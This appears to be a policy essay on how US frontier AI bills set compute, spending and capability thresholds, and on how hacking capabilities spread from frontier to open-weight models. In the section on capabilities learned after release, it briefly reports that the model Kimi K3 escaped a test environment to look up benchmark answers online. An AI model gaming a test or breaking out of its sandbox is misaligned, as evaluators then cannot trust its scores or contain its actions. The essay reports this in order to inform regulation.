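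Section 3(f) of the FRONTIER Act lets the Under Secretary increase, but not reduce, the compute, revenue and spending thresholds by regulation. At least every two years, the Under Secretary must review the thresholds, decide "whether an increase is warranted" and publish the reasons. Any change takes effect at least 180 days after the final regulation is published.

The same section requires the Under Secretary to set each threshold at the level that best includes models and developers that present catastrophic risk and excludes those that don't. The factors to consider include advances in algorithmic and hardware efficiency and changes in training costs. When a hazard comes to require less compute, covering the models that present it calls for a lower compute threshold, but the Under Secretary can only leave the threshold unchanged or raise it.

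In the earlier worked example, a hazard that first needed 10^26 FLOP needs only 1.1 × 10^25 two years later, around the time of the first review. With the threshold still at 10^26, the coverage gap would be a factor of nine. Raising the threshold to 2 × 10^26, perhaps to spare companies whose models had proved harmless, would double the gap to a factor of 18. At best, the Under Secretary could keep the regulation from widening the gap.

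The spending thresholds have a similar problem, because a developer can eventually build a hazardous model for far less than $1 billion. Inflation has the opposite effect, bringing more companies over a fixed dollar threshold, which gives the Under Secretary a good reason to raise it modestly. But at 3% a year, inflation would reduce the real value of the $1 billion threshold by only about 6% in two years, much less than the fall in the compute needed to build a hazardous model.

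Increase-only thresholds are a reasonable way to limit regulatory creep, since they assure small companies that an official can't extend the law to them without a vote in Congress. They also suit a law that aims to follow the frontier. The Center for AI Policy's 2024 model bill had the opposite bias, with annual reviews that favoured stricter rules. The difficulty with Section 3(f) of the FRONTIER Act is that it sets a goal based on danger but only lets the regulator raise thresholds, which suits a law about the frontier.

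McCandlish disclosed that most of Anthropic's 2026 models each took less than 10^26 FLOP to train, so the problem may already exist. The bill counts compute from fine-tuning and reinforcement learning as well as the original training run. If those models are under the threshold with all of that included, they aren't frontier models under the bill. Anthropic would still be a frontier developer if it had trained any other model above the threshold, but it wouldn't have to publish reports on the smaller models, and the Secretary couldn't use an emergency order against them. Only Congress could lower the threshold to include them.

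### Whether states could fill the gap

State laws might cover smaller models that the federal threshold misses, but the July bill would restrict them. According to Trahan's office, states could not impose new duties on AI developers for transparency about frontier AI's catastrophic risks, independent audits or incident reporting. The office's summary lists SB 53, RAISE and SB 315 as the kind of law this clause targets. States could still protect minors and regulate how people and businesses use AI. The Foundation for American Innovation, which supports the bill, also says it would override new state laws on these subjects but generally preserve state authority over deployment and use.

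Whether a state could regulate a dangerous model below 10^26 FLOP would depend on how courts read "frontier AI" in that clause. If the term covers only models above the threshold, a state could add its own hazard floor beneath the federal tiers. Under a broader reading, neither the states nor the federal regulator could add one.

Pre-emption, the replacement of state law by federal law, had already divided people who liked the rest of the June draft. Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, called the draft the best federal framework for frontier AI safety yet proposed, but judged that its sweeping pre-emption made it harmful on balance. Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI praised its attention to catastrophic risk but also opposed the pre-emption. These objections are stronger when thresholds can only rise, because states are then the most obvious source of rules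 for hazards that reach cheaper models.

### Anthropic's draft and the dispute over 10^25

In October 2026 Politico published a draft federal bill that Anthropic had circulated in Congress. Safety advocates who criticised it focused mostly on enforcement. Hashim (2026) explains in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* that both this draft and the FRONTIER Act would require outside evaluators, but Anthropic's version had no licences or standards for them. Bullock expected evaluators to compete by offering cheap and undemanding audits. To block a dangerous model, the Commerce Department would have to persuade a federal court, which would owe no deference to the department or the evaluators. The court would have to consider how an order might harm the developer, its users and the public. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode pointed out that the draft did not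 require the court to consider the harm of letting the model stay in use.

The draft also gave the Commerce Department no power to set standards for evaluators or to define what makes a model safe. Since it would pre-empt state laws too, stronger rules could come only from another act of Congress. Hashim considers its provisions on company security, models that escape containment and the automation of AI research better than the FRONTIER Act's. Anthony Cimino, Anthropic's head of federal affairs, said in a statement that the draft translated the company's existing policy ideas but left out some of what it wanted (Mowshowitz, 2026, *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*). The company promised revisions (Stanciuc, 2026, *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*).

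David Sacks, formerly an AI adviser to President Trump, argued by contrast that the draft was too broad because it treated models above 10^25 FLOP as frontier models. He wrote that the ideas might be reasonable for true frontier companies, but that the bill would "eventually sweep in most of Silicon Valley" (24/7 Wall St., *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns*, 2026). He repeated the complaint on 30 November. EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* puts leading models at about 10^27 FLOP, a hundred times the proposed threshold, and reports his argument that rich laboratories could absorb the costs more easily than smaller rivals.

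Sacks is right that a constant threshold of 10^25 FLOP would cover more companies every year as computing got cheaper. That threshold is also far too low to identify the frontier if the frontier is at 10^27. But McCandlish's disclosure complicates that argument, because it suggests that some leading models use less than a tenth of the compute in EconoTimes' figure. A threshold of 10^26 would miss those models, while one of 10^25 would cover any of them trained with at least that much compute.

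A low threshold is easier to defend as a way to find hazardous models than as a definition of the frontier. In the earlier example, a threshold of 10^25 FLOP caught a new hazard for about 25 months longer than one of 10^26. The cost to start-ups depends on what the law requires once they cross the threshold, and tiers by developer size could reduce that cost. A law could require every developer above 10^25 FLOP to run a few standard tests and report the results, and reserve audits and ongoing verification for companies that could afford them. But any developer whose tests found a serious hazard would need safeguards, whatever its size.

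### The bills of December 2026

Saxena (2026) reported in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* that House committees had approved 11 AI bills by mid-September 2026, but none had reached the full House. By early December, three proposals more ambitious than those bills were circulating. Trahan had revised the FRONTIER Act, though Obernolte had not formally joined the new version. On 2 December, Representatives Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer released a discussion draft of the SAFE AI Act, the only one of the three with sponsors from both parties. Senator Adam Schiff, a California Democrat, announced his MONITOR Act the next day in a release carried by Targeted News Service.

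Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *The strongest AI bills yet*, find a common structure. Each bill would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, establish evaluations for advanced AI and let the government block dangerous models. They differ in who does the testing and how much a company must prove before release:

| Bill | Who evaluates models | Main control |
|---|---|---|
| Revised FRONTIER Act | Independent verification organisations | The government can block dangerous models, but sets no binding safety standards |
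| MONITOR Act | Independent verification organisations | A developer needs approval before releasing an advanced model |
| SAFE AI Act draft | Government evaluators working inside AI companies | Models must meet government safety standards before internal or external deployment |

None of the three would override stronger state laws, a major change from the July bill. Sara Jacobs called the SAFE AI Act "a floor – not a ceiling" in her office's *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026). She meant a national minimum that states may exceed, not a floor based on dangerous capabilities. A state could therefore write rules for hazardous models that the federal law missed.

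The SAFE AI Act draft would also add something like an upper limit to American law. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's AI testing body, could require companies to observe "bounds on the rate of growth in capabilities" or on the resources they put into developing frontier models. CAISI could also require a certain level of human oversight, which Hashim and colleagues think would in effect let it ban fully automated AI research. A limit on growth would allow each model to surpass the last by only so much in a given time, whereas the limits that MIRI and Aguirre propose stop development at a particular amount of compute.

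Such a limit could give a regulator more time to deal with known hazards. In the earlier example, a frontier-indexed tier began to miss a new hazard after about 10 months. If CAISI held the growth of the largest run to twofold a year instead of fivefold, the tier would begin to miss it after about 15 months. A limit on the leaders' spending or compute doesn't stop others from catching up, and might help them.

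The draft's slow timetable would use up much of the time gained. The Commerce Secretary would get emergency powers almost immediately, but most of the other measures would take effect only after 18 months. If efficiency tripled each year, a hazard that required 10^26 FLOP when Congress passed the law would require about 1.9 × 10^25 FLOP 18 months later. The White House has given frontier developers until 31 December 2026 to hire external safety auditors. Hashim and colleagues say the MONITOR Act's approval requirement would in effect formalise the administration's current approach.

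The policy paper *A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026) proposes a more direct way to build a hazard floor, in which the government would define a common scale of AI hazard levels and the safeguards each level requires. The scale is modelled on the way American agencies already sort nuclear facilities into hazard categories and laboratories into biosafety levels. The National Institute of Standards and Technology, the Department of Energy's laboratories, and defence, intelligence and health agencies would together write levels for weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and loss of control, test them against real incidents and publish them within six months. A small laboratory that handles a deadly virus must meet the biosafety rules for that virus, however little money it has. Likewise, a start-up with a model at a high hazard level would need the same safeguards as the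 largest developer.

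## The case for a single moving line, or for no compute tiers

Rules modelled on biosafety levels would apply to any start-up or university that could train a model with a dangerous capability. Critics of a permanent hazard floor think that covering all of these developers would make the floor unworkable. Some would keep only the moving top tier and deal with older models by strengthening society's defences. Others would stop sorting models by compute and either regulate large developers as companies or test models directly for danger.

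### One line that follows the frontier

Maldonado bases the case for a single moving line on the purpose of frontier laws. Legislators wrote unusual duties, such as catastrophic-risk frameworks and audits, for a handful of models that might cause mass casualties or billion-dollar damage. Grok 3, released in February 2025, was the first model to pass 10^26 FLOP. Maldonado cites Epoch AI's projection that about 30 notable models will exceed that figure by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030.

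If the figure stays in law, developers of many ordinary models will have to pay for risk frameworks and audits. Officials will also find it harder to justify duties meant for exceptional models once 200 models qualify. Maldonado wants Congress to direct CAISI to write a definition based on the capabilities that create catastrophic risk and to update it regularly. Other laws would deal with discrimination and surveillance, which depend on how people use a system.

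A moving line can be based on performance instead of compute. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) defines frontier AI as general-purpose models and systems no more than a year behind the state of the art on a broad set of benchmarks. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, has a similar definition, covering any model that outperforms all others that have been widely deployed for at least 12 months. Both definitions automatically account for better algorithms because they compare results.

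They also stop covering known hazards. Suppose that the best model of January 2026 could help a novice make a biological weapon and went into wide use that month. Under the Forum's definition, a new model that only equalled it in January 2027 would not be a frontier model. *Frontier AI Auditing* acknowledges the related problem that a system trained on certain kinds of data might be dangerous in one area despite poor general scores.

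Maldonado's definition would run into the same difficulty. CAISI would have to base it on dangerous capabilities and also keep the category small. It can do both while only a few models can help with a weapon. Once a hundred can, CAISI must either let the category grow or drop models that are still just as dangerous. Supporters of a single line need another way to protect against the models it drops, and several propose measures outside AI regulation.

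### Why a permanent floor might not hold

In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, Toner accepts much of the reasoning behind the hybrid but draws a different conclusion about the floor. She distinguishes frontier targets, such as tracking progress towards AGI, from fixed-capability targets, such as keeping terrorists away from any model that could help a novice to engineer smallpox. Regulators can pursue frontier targets by watching a few expensive projects, but fixed-capability targets get harder to meet every year because the cost of reproducing a given capability keeps falling.

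Toner illustrates this by imagining that nuclear weapons needed less and less uranium. Inspectors could begin by watching a few enrichment plants, but they would eventually have to watch anyone with a large plot of land, since soil contains traces of uranium. In the earlier worked example, a hazard that first needed 10^26 FLOP would need about 4 × 10^23 after five years. At 2024 prices, the computing cost would fall from $70 million to about $290,000, which many university departments could afford.

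Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues (2024) make the same point with GPT-3 in *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI*. By one estimate, the computing to train it in 2020 cost at least $4.6 million. Two years later, the company Mosaic offered the same performance for a tenth of the price. By 2024, 29 organisations had trained 56 models with more compute than GPT-3. Bernardi and colleagues conclude that rules aimed at an absolute level of capability would apply to ever smaller developers and perhaps eventually to individual citizens. They call that impractical and undesirable, and think rules based on relative performance may remain feasible for longer.

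Strict controls also block useful work. Removing virology from a model's knowledge may hinder a terrorist, but it also hinders students and the scientists who fight disease.

### Using the lag to build defences

Toner instead proposes treating the lag between frontier models and widely available ones as an "adaptation buffer", during which people know what malicious users will soon be able to do and can prepare for it. For cyberattacks, governments could help power and water companies rework their security, and developers could build each new frontier capability into defensive software before attackers get it. Preparations for biological threats include screening orders for synthetic DNA, stockpiling protective equipment and developing vaccines that work against many pathogens.

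The buffer starts when experts can clearly forecast a dangerous capability and ends when the capability is widely available. Society can lengthen it by forecasting earlier or by delaying the spread. A moving top tier helps with forecasting because it makes the leading developers test their models and report what they find. Toner also supports limited efforts to delay the spread, such as keeping the newest models private for a time, but she objects to controls meant to last indefinitely.

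Bernardi and colleagues classify protective measures by when they act. If a terrorist group might use AI to attack a power grid, *avoidance* makes the attempt less likely, for example through international agreements to catch and prosecute attackers. *Defence* makes the attack less likely to succeed, perhaps by using AI to find and repair flaws in the grid's software. *Remedy* limits the damage afterwards, as backup generators in hospitals do. All of these work against any model the group might use, including one that a foreign developer released without safeguards.

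Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, argue that such resilience is the most neglected defence against AI risks and must become central. They expect highly capable models to remain widely available whatever regulators do. Kapoor and Narayanan argue in an earlier Knight First Amendment Institute essay, *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*, that efforts to keep dangerous AI from spreading are brittle because they depend on a single chokepoint. If a government relied on these efforts and neglected other defences, one discovery that made training much cheaper could leave everyone exposed at once.

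Their main precedent is computer security. Software companies responded to internet worms by improving browsers and operating systems, issuing patches faster and paying outsiders to report flaws. Governments did not restrict access to computers. For years, automated tools have been better than unaided people at finding flaws, and anyone can download them. Defenders gained from these tools because they could examine their own systems more deeply than an attacker could.

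Kapoor and Narayanan also worry about what enforcement would require. They call an intervention "extraordinary" to the extent that it acts on anticipated harm, burdens people who aren't directly responsible for the harm, and bypasses normal lawmaking. A legislature could pass a hazard floor through normal lawmaking. The floor would apply only to models with a demonstrated capability, but it would still act before anyone had used them for an attack. It would also burden developers for crimes that others might commit, and enforcing it against open-weight models could lead to the licensing of publication that Kapoor and Narayanan fear.

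### If the defences come too late

One objection is that some hazards may have no adequate defence when they spread. A company can distribute a software patch in days, but a new vaccine has to be developed, trialled and manufactured. Kapoor and Narayanan answer that a biological attack also takes materials, equipment and practical skill, and that governments can tighten control over materials and equipment now. This would stop some attackers, but it would be less effective if AI also supplies more of the skill, or if one supplier somewhere fails to screen its orders.

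Toner concedes much of this. If AI advances so fast that several new threats arrive within a few years, she doesn't "particularly like our chances". Someone might also find a technique that suddenly makes models already in circulation much better at hacking, in which case there would be no buffer. She limits her argument to misuse by people, and is much less confident that adaptation would work against AI systems that escape human control, because society has no experience of that problem.

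Societies have a mixed record of adapting to harms. Speed limits and safety campaigns helped reduce pedestrian deaths in Britain, but societies took decades to act on the dangers of smoking. Bernardi and colleagues note that adaptation after the fact may be no use where the damage is permanent. They present adaptation as a complement to controls on AI models, so their paper doesn't support abandoning a floor altogether.

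Resilience also depends on coordination, which governments have so far done badly. The Knight First Amendment Institute essay acknowledges that many agencies, utilities and local bodies have to act together, and that the American federal government has shown little capacity to organise them. Schools, hospitals and power grids remain poorly defended. Pendleton, Levite and Kolasky (2026), in *Load-Bearing*, warn that American infrastructure operators are adopting AI faster than they can guard against its risks.

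Much of the disagreement is therefore about how long a floor should last. Toner wants to slow the spread of a dangerous capability while defences catch up, and a hazard floor could do that. Lawmakers could require the regulator to review each hazard and remove it from the floor once defences had made it manageable, so a hazard with no defence would stay. Enforcement would still cost more each year, but a floor that delayed the spread by two years might be worth having even if it failed afterwards. A single moving line provides no such delay for models that have dropped below it.

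### Regulating the developer instead

Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, would make the developer rather than the model the trigger for regulation. Their sample law covers anyone who spent more than $1 billion on research and development for broadly capable AI in the previous calendar year, or who plans to in the current one. Many American laws already sort developers by size, but they first use compute to decide which developers and models to cover. Ball and Ramakrishnan would drop the compute test. Their spending test would also cover a rich laboratory with no customers, which a revenue test would miss.

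Ball and Ramakrishnan think frontier AI is closer to banking than to drug-making, because its products change quickly and much of the risk comes from how the company behaves. Regulators approve new drugs one by one because a drug doesn't usually become riskier after it leaves the factory, but they supervise the bank itself because its products can become dangerous overnight if it is badly managed.

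Some of those risks don't come from any particular model. A company might let a foreign government steal the design of a powerful new training method, or fail to notice that an employee is sabotaging its safety systems. Other risks come from combining models, and rules based on testing one model at a time would miss them. Suppose a developer has removed dangerous biological knowledge from a highly capable AI agent, but also has an older, weaker model that still has that knowledge. Each might pass a test alone, but together they could plan and carry out work that neither could manage by itself.

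Regulating the company also avoids some awkward definitions. Under a compute threshold, lawmakers have to decide whether to count failed training runs and the compute used to generate artificial training data. Automated research makes this harder. If a model above the threshold discovers a more efficient design, and the company uses it to train a successor below the threshold, should the law cover the successor? Ball and Ramakrishnan don't think such questions are unanswerable, but each state might answer them differently. A covered company could instead report at regular intervals on any dangerous capabilities it had found, so nobody would need to define a "new model".

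They also argue that using dangerous capabilities as the trigger gives a company a reason not to look for them, because the company is regulated only if it finds something dangerous. A hybrid can reduce this problem by requiring every developer above a screening threshold to run the tests, although developers below the threshold would still have a reason not to look.

A company might try to stay under the $1 billion threshold by dividing its research among subsidiaries. Courts and regulators have long dealt with this tactic in banking, labour and bankruptcy law, where they can treat companies under common control as one. Ball and Ramakrishnan expect evasion to be easy to spot because only five to ten American firms develop frontier systems.

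Small firms with dangerous models are a much bigger problem. In the worked example, two years after a hazard first appears, building a model that poses it takes about $8 million of computing, less than 1% of the spending that would bring a company under the sample law. Ball and Ramakrishnan raise this objection and admit that they have no very good answer. If only a manageable number of smaller firms could build such models, a second set of company-based rules might cover them. Beyond that, they see only strict controls on using and possessing powerful models, which would threaten personal liberty and might not work, and heavy investment in protecting infrastructure. They argue that large developers would still need their own rules, because the most advanced systems would still pose distinctive risks.

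In a note to their paper, Ball and Ramakrishnan write that lawmakers might reasonably consider a trigger for any developer whose model clearly shows certain highly dangerous capabilities. That would be a hazard floor, which brings their position considerably closer to the hybrid. They advise caution because experts still disagreed in 2025 about which capabilities should count and what evidence would prove them. Better tests would therefore weaken this objection.

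### Hooker's critique of compute lines

Hooker published the fullest attack on compute thresholds in July 2024, when the American order and the EU AI Act had just made them prominent. Neither text explained its choice of threshold, 10^26 in the order and 10^25 in the Act. Hooker argued that nobody could have justified the choice, because researchers were poor at predicting which abilities would appear at which scale. Officials would examine too many models if they set the figure too low, and the threshold would have no practical effect if they set it too high.

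The evidence came partly from a public leaderboard of language models, on which small models increasingly beat much larger ones. Aya 23, with 8 billion parameters, easily outperformed BLOOM, with 176 billion. Hooker attributed such results to better data and training methods. The comparison is weaker evidence about training compute than it looks, because compute depends on the amount of training text as well as the number of parameters. A model with 8 billion parameters uses as much compute as one with 176 billion if it trains on 22 times as much text. But the broader claim that compute was becoming a less reliable guide to performance has held up well.

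Hooker also warned about inference compute, which these thresholds ignore. Two months later OpenAI released o1, which reasons at length before it replies. Ball and Ramakrishnan use its smaller version, o1-mini, as their main example of a capable model that SB 1047's threshold would almost certainly have missed. *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025) also argues that using more inference compute threatens training thresholds, but that the gains are limited, since a model of GPT-4's ability might make little use of 100,000 times as much.

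*The LLM Mirage* (2026) finds the same mismatch in American controls on chip exports. Officials wanted to prevent effects such as an adversary's use of AI in weapons, but wrote rules about chip speed and training compute. The rules were easy to enforce but only loosely connected to those effects.

Hooker's essay would still keep thresholds, but it recommends one that adjusts itself to a percentile of the models released each year, using an index of several risk measures instead of compute alone. A line at the 95th percentile would cover 10 models if developers released 200, and 50 if they released 1,000 the next year. A percentile fixes the share of models covered, not the number, and releasing many weak models would lower the line. Developers also couldn't know exactly where the line was until the year ended. Like a relative line based on compute, it would let an old hazard fall out of coverage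 unless the index gave great weight to particular dangers.

### Testing for danger directly

Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, describe two kinds of threshold that could replace compute in the most important decisions. A capability threshold specifies something a model can do, such as guiding a novice through making a pathogen. A risk threshold specifies how much harm is acceptable, and with what probability. Other industries already use risk thresholds. American aviation rules, for example, allow at most a one-in-a-billion chance per flight-hour of a failure that would prevent safe flight and landing.

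Society cares about risk, but the risk from AI is very hard to estimate. Few serious incidents have occurred, and the relevant knowledge is divided, since companies know what their models can do while governments know more about terrorists. Koessler and her co-authors therefore recommend using risk thresholds mainly to help set capability thresholds, which testers can check more reliably.

An invented example shows the steps. Suppose a government will accept at most a 1 in 10,000 yearly chance that a model leads to a biological attack that would not otherwise have happened. It also estimates that 20 groups a year would try to use the model for one. To a close approximation:

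added yearly chance of an attack = number of groups that try × increase in each group's chance of success

The model may then raise each group's chance of success by no more than 1 in 200,000. Specialists would work out what level of laboratory skill would have that effect and set the capability threshold there. If better screening of DNA orders stopped half of the groups, the permitted increase would double to 1 in 100,000, and the capability threshold could rise.

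This connects the floor to the adaptation argument, because the acceptable risk stays fixed while the capability that triggers safeguards depends partly on how well society can defend itself. But the method can't yet decide cases alone. In this example, no trial with human volunteers could detect an increase of 1 in 200,000, so the result would rest on expert judgment. Companies would have reason to understate the risk, although a regulator could make this harder by asking separate assessors to estimate each step of an attack.

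If a company measures only the risk its model adds to that of models already on the market, each new dangerous model may seem to add almost nothing, and every developer could justify releasing one by pointing to the others. A floor based on added risk would therefore need a baseline that excludes comparable AI models. Otherwise, it would stop applying as soon as one dangerous model became widely available.

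Someone outside the company also has to enforce the threshold. According to ARI's 2026 policy paper *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance*, all three leading developers have retreated from their safety promises, or found ways around them, within the past two years. That counts against leaving capability thresholds to companies, but not against setting them in law.

The standard objection to testing models directly is that someone must first decide which ones to test. The Transformer essay, which made this case against testing everything, adds that the usual alternatives to compute are worse filters. A model's user numbers and demonstrated impact, for instance, are known only after release. Heim and Koessler consider it misguided to debate which kind of threshold is better, because capability thresholds supplement compute thresholds. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* also keeps compute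 as an initial filter, and even Ansari, who emphasises what training compute leaves out, considers it a useful pre-screen.

The reply shows that regulators need a filter, but not that the filter must use compute. According to Ball and Ramakrishnan, a filter at 10^26 FLOP would probably miss OpenAI's o3-mini, a small model that matched the full-size o1 in mathematics and coding. A short, cheap benchmark test might work better for finished models. Compute would still be useful before training, when there is no model to test.

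### The facts in dispute

The case against a permanent capability floor is strongest if dangerous capabilities spread too fast to contain but slowly enough to prepare for. Kapoor and Narayanan put the gap between frontier and publicly available models at a few months at most. Toner writes that a task that needs a world-class computing cluster can often run on a high-end gaming chip a couple of years later. These estimates measure different things, and a dangerous capability might be publicly available long before it can run on a gaming chip. A short lag makes a permanent floor harder to enforce, but it also leaves less time to build defences.

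Defences will probably catch up with some hazards and not others. If software companies can repair flaws as quickly as widely available models find them, a permanent floor for hacking ability would burden developers for little benefit. A permanent floor would be easier to justify for models that could help someone make a pathogen with no vaccine or treatment. People who generalise from computer security or from biology may each be right about their own field.

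The burden of a floor depends on how many models it covers. Kumar and Manning forecast that 81 models will have passed 10^26 FLOP by the end of 2028, and 165 will have passed 10^25. A hazard floor would bind only models with a dangerous capability, whatever their size, and we can't work out that number from compute counts alone. The objection that a floor would burden ordinary developers is much weaker if the number is a few dozen, but if it is thousands, Toner's comparison with uranium in the soil becomes apt.

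Officials would also have more to do under a hybrid than under the alternatives. They would have to raise the frontier line as the best models improved and lower the screening line for known hazards as algorithms improved. Ball and Ramakrishnan expect a spending trigger to need changing much less often than either line. The EU hasn't yet updated even its single line for systemic risk. Bertuzzi describes updating it as an early test of whether the AI Act can keep up with the market while giving companies predictable rules.

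## How dangerous capabilities arise at the frontier and spread below it

A hybrid makes sense only if new dangers appear first in the most advanced models and later reach models far below the frontier. The top tier would apply to the wrong companies if dangers were just as likely to start in ordinary models, and the hazard floor would cover few models if dangers never spread. Most of the evidence from 2026 concerns hacking, because testers can see whether an attack worked. There is much less evidence about biology.

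### Hacking skills that appeared first at the frontier

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview. The company was so worried about the model's hacking skills that it gave access only to organisations working to secure important software. Anthropic reported that a user could direct Mythos to find and exploit zero-day flaws (ones unknown to the software's makers) in every major operating system and web browser.

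An attacker has to find a flaw and then build an exploit, which is code that uses the flaw to make a program do something it shouldn't. Epoch AI, in *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), reviewed the public evidence on both skills and found a clear jump only in building exploits. It combined about 15 hacking benchmarks into one index and compared each model with the trend since early 2025. Mythos was about seven months ahead of the trend, with a 90% confidence interval of 3 to 13 months. OpenAI's GPT-5.5, released the same month, was about three months ahead.

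One of those benchmarks, ExploitBench, uses 41 real flaws in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs JavaScript. The tester gives the model a vulnerable copy of V8 and the patch that fixes it, and the model tries to build the most powerful exploit it can. It scores points for steps that range from crashing the program to running arbitrary code. In CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026), Mythos scored 57% of the available points, GPT-5.5 41% and Claude Opus 4.8 38%. GLM-5.2, probably the best open-weight model when it came out in June, scored 21%.

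Anthropic ran a broader test on about 7,000 entry points in open-source software and graded the results on a five-level severity scale. According to SecureWorld's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos Autonomously Discovers, Exploits Zero-Days*, Claude Opus 4.6 got no higher than level 3, which it reached once. Mythos reached level 5, full control over what the program does next, on 10 fully patched targets. Anthropic had not explicitly trained Mythos to do this, and the skill came with general improvements in reasoning about code and working independently. A regulator reading the training plan would have had little reason to expect it, which is an argument for the open-ended search for dangers that a top tier requires.

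Capabilities arrived in the same order on CyScenarioBench, a test of complete attacks. Irregular's *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* reports that every publicly evaluated model scored zero at the end of 2025. Closed models were the first to score above zero. By June 2026, Opus 4.8 completed 16.6% of runs, Mythos Preview 29.2% and its successor, Mythos 5, 36.7%. Meta's Muse Spark still scored zero, although it was close to the leaders on Epoch AI's index of general ability. Regulators can therefore use high general scores to decide which models to test, but not to determine which are dangerous.

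Mythos could also attack flaws that software makers had already fixed. *Measuring LLMs' impact on N-day exploits* (Xiao, Abbott and colleagues, 2026) studied public flaws that many users haven't yet patched. Such flaws can be more dangerous than zero-days, because the patch shows an attacker where to look. Mythos built eight exploits from 18 Firefox patches and eight complete attack chains from 21 patches to the core of Windows, while publicly available models built fewer.

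### Dangers that don't start with the biggest models

The evidence is weaker for finding software flaws. AISLE, a start-up, reported that some small open models could recognise several of the flaws Anthropic had used to showcase Mythos. Recognising a flaw is easier than finding it in a large program, so this doesn't show that the small models match Mythos. But it suggests that some of the danger already existed well below the frontier, and that few people had looked for it there. Epoch AI notes that Anthropic's programme included up to $100 million in credits for its models, so the surge of discoveries in spring 2026 may partly reflect the money spent on looking.

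The largest training runs don't always produce the most capable models either. Epoch AI estimates that xAI's Grok 4 took 5.0 × 10^26 FLOP to train, nearly eight times its estimate for GPT-5. Yet GPT-5, released a month later, scored higher on Epoch's general index. McCandlish's disclosure also implies that a top tier reaching one order of magnitude below the largest run would miss most of Anthropic's 2026 models, if that run is now around 10^27 FLOP. New dangers are therefore much more likely to appear first in a top tier defined by capability than in one defined by compute.

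Specialised biological models are a possible exception under either definition. AlphaFold used 10^20 FLOP, less than a fifty-thousandth of the compute behind Kimi K2.5, an open-weight language model that is itself far from the largest. Predicting a protein's shape is a long way from making a pathogen, and the user still needs laboratory skills, so AlphaFold's success doesn't show that a small biological model is dangerous. But a general benchmark would be no better than a compute threshold at identifying a small model that designed toxins or viruses, so a hazard floor would need a separate screen for biological models.

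People also continue to learn what a model can do after its release, as they did with GPT-3. In August 2026 Kimi K3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, drew scrutiny because it had escaped a test environment to look up a benchmark's answers online. That June, the Trump administration had used export controls to stop Anthropic from giving foreign nationals access to Fable 5, a model in the same class as Mythos, which in practice forced the company to withdraw it after release. Bullock writes that a vulnerability prompted the order, that people disagreed about how serious it was, and that the government seemed to have been caught by surprise. Once people had downloaded Kimi K3, nobody could have withdrawn it as Anthropic withdrew Fable 5.

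### How long the leaders' advantage lasts

Current estimates put the best open-weight models less than a year behind the best closed ones. The usual method is to take an open model's score and find when a closed model first reached it. Raschka (2026) did this in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, using an index designed to compare models over time. When Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro on 4 November, the model matched one that Anthropic had released 64 days earlier. By 3 December no open model had overtaken Kimi K3.1 Pro, so the lag had grown to 93 days. The best American open model, Amazon Ergo, was 175 days behind at release.

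Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) measured hacking ability separately in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* It gave each model 70 short tasks, from ones a data analyst might manage to ones that need a decade of experience. It also tested the models on simulated networks, including one where a complete attack has 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 matched closed models released four months earlier on the short tasks. On the 32-step attack, it got as far as a model released nearly seven months earlier.

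Other estimates use different tests. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) compares the length of the tasks that models can complete. Barry, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, uses Epoch AI's hacking index. *How far behind are open models?* uses 17 benchmarks and separates those with public questions from those with secret questions.

| Estimate | What it compares | Lag of open-weight models |
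|---|---|---|
| Raschka, December 2026 | General ability | About 2 to 6 months for several leading releases |
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | General ability | 4 months on average |
| Mozilla, September 2026 | Length of tasks completed | About 4.4 months |
| CAISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2's general ability and hacking | About 6 months and 4 months |
| AISI, 2026 | Hacking | 4 to 7 months |
| Barry, October 2026 | Hacking | 6 to 7 months |
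| *How far behind are open models?* | Public and secret benchmarks | 4 to 6 months and 8 to 10 months |

The last row suggests that many of the shorter estimates are too short. Developers can prepare a model for public test questions, even by accident, so secret tests measure ability better.

AISI found that the hacking gap had narrowed from the 6 to 10 months it measured through most of 2025. It warned that open models might not match the large jumps of Mythos and GPT-5.5 as quickly, and a joint test with CAISI supported this warning. CAISI reported that on the same 32-step attack, Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, while the American models with the strongest hacking skills reached step 28.5. The difference was starker on ExploitBench, where K3 earned 32% of the points but, as TechInformed reports, never gained the ability to run arbitrary code on any of the 41 flaws. The strongest comparison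 models did so on an average of 20. K3 would therefore have met a capability floor set at partial progress towards an exploit, but not one set at complete control.

A White House adviser has alleged that K3's developer trained it on the outputs of Anthropic's models, which could explain why K3's performance is uneven. The Decoder points out that Anthropic's filters block advanced hacking requests, so there would have been few examples of that skill to copy. If this is right, safeguards at the frontier slow the spread of dangerous skills even when general ability spreads quickly. That would be an extra benefit of regulating the leaders.

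All of these estimates count from a closed model's public release. Raschka notes that laboratories may have reached the same scores earlier with models they kept private. A regulator with access to internal models would therefore get more warning than the table suggests.

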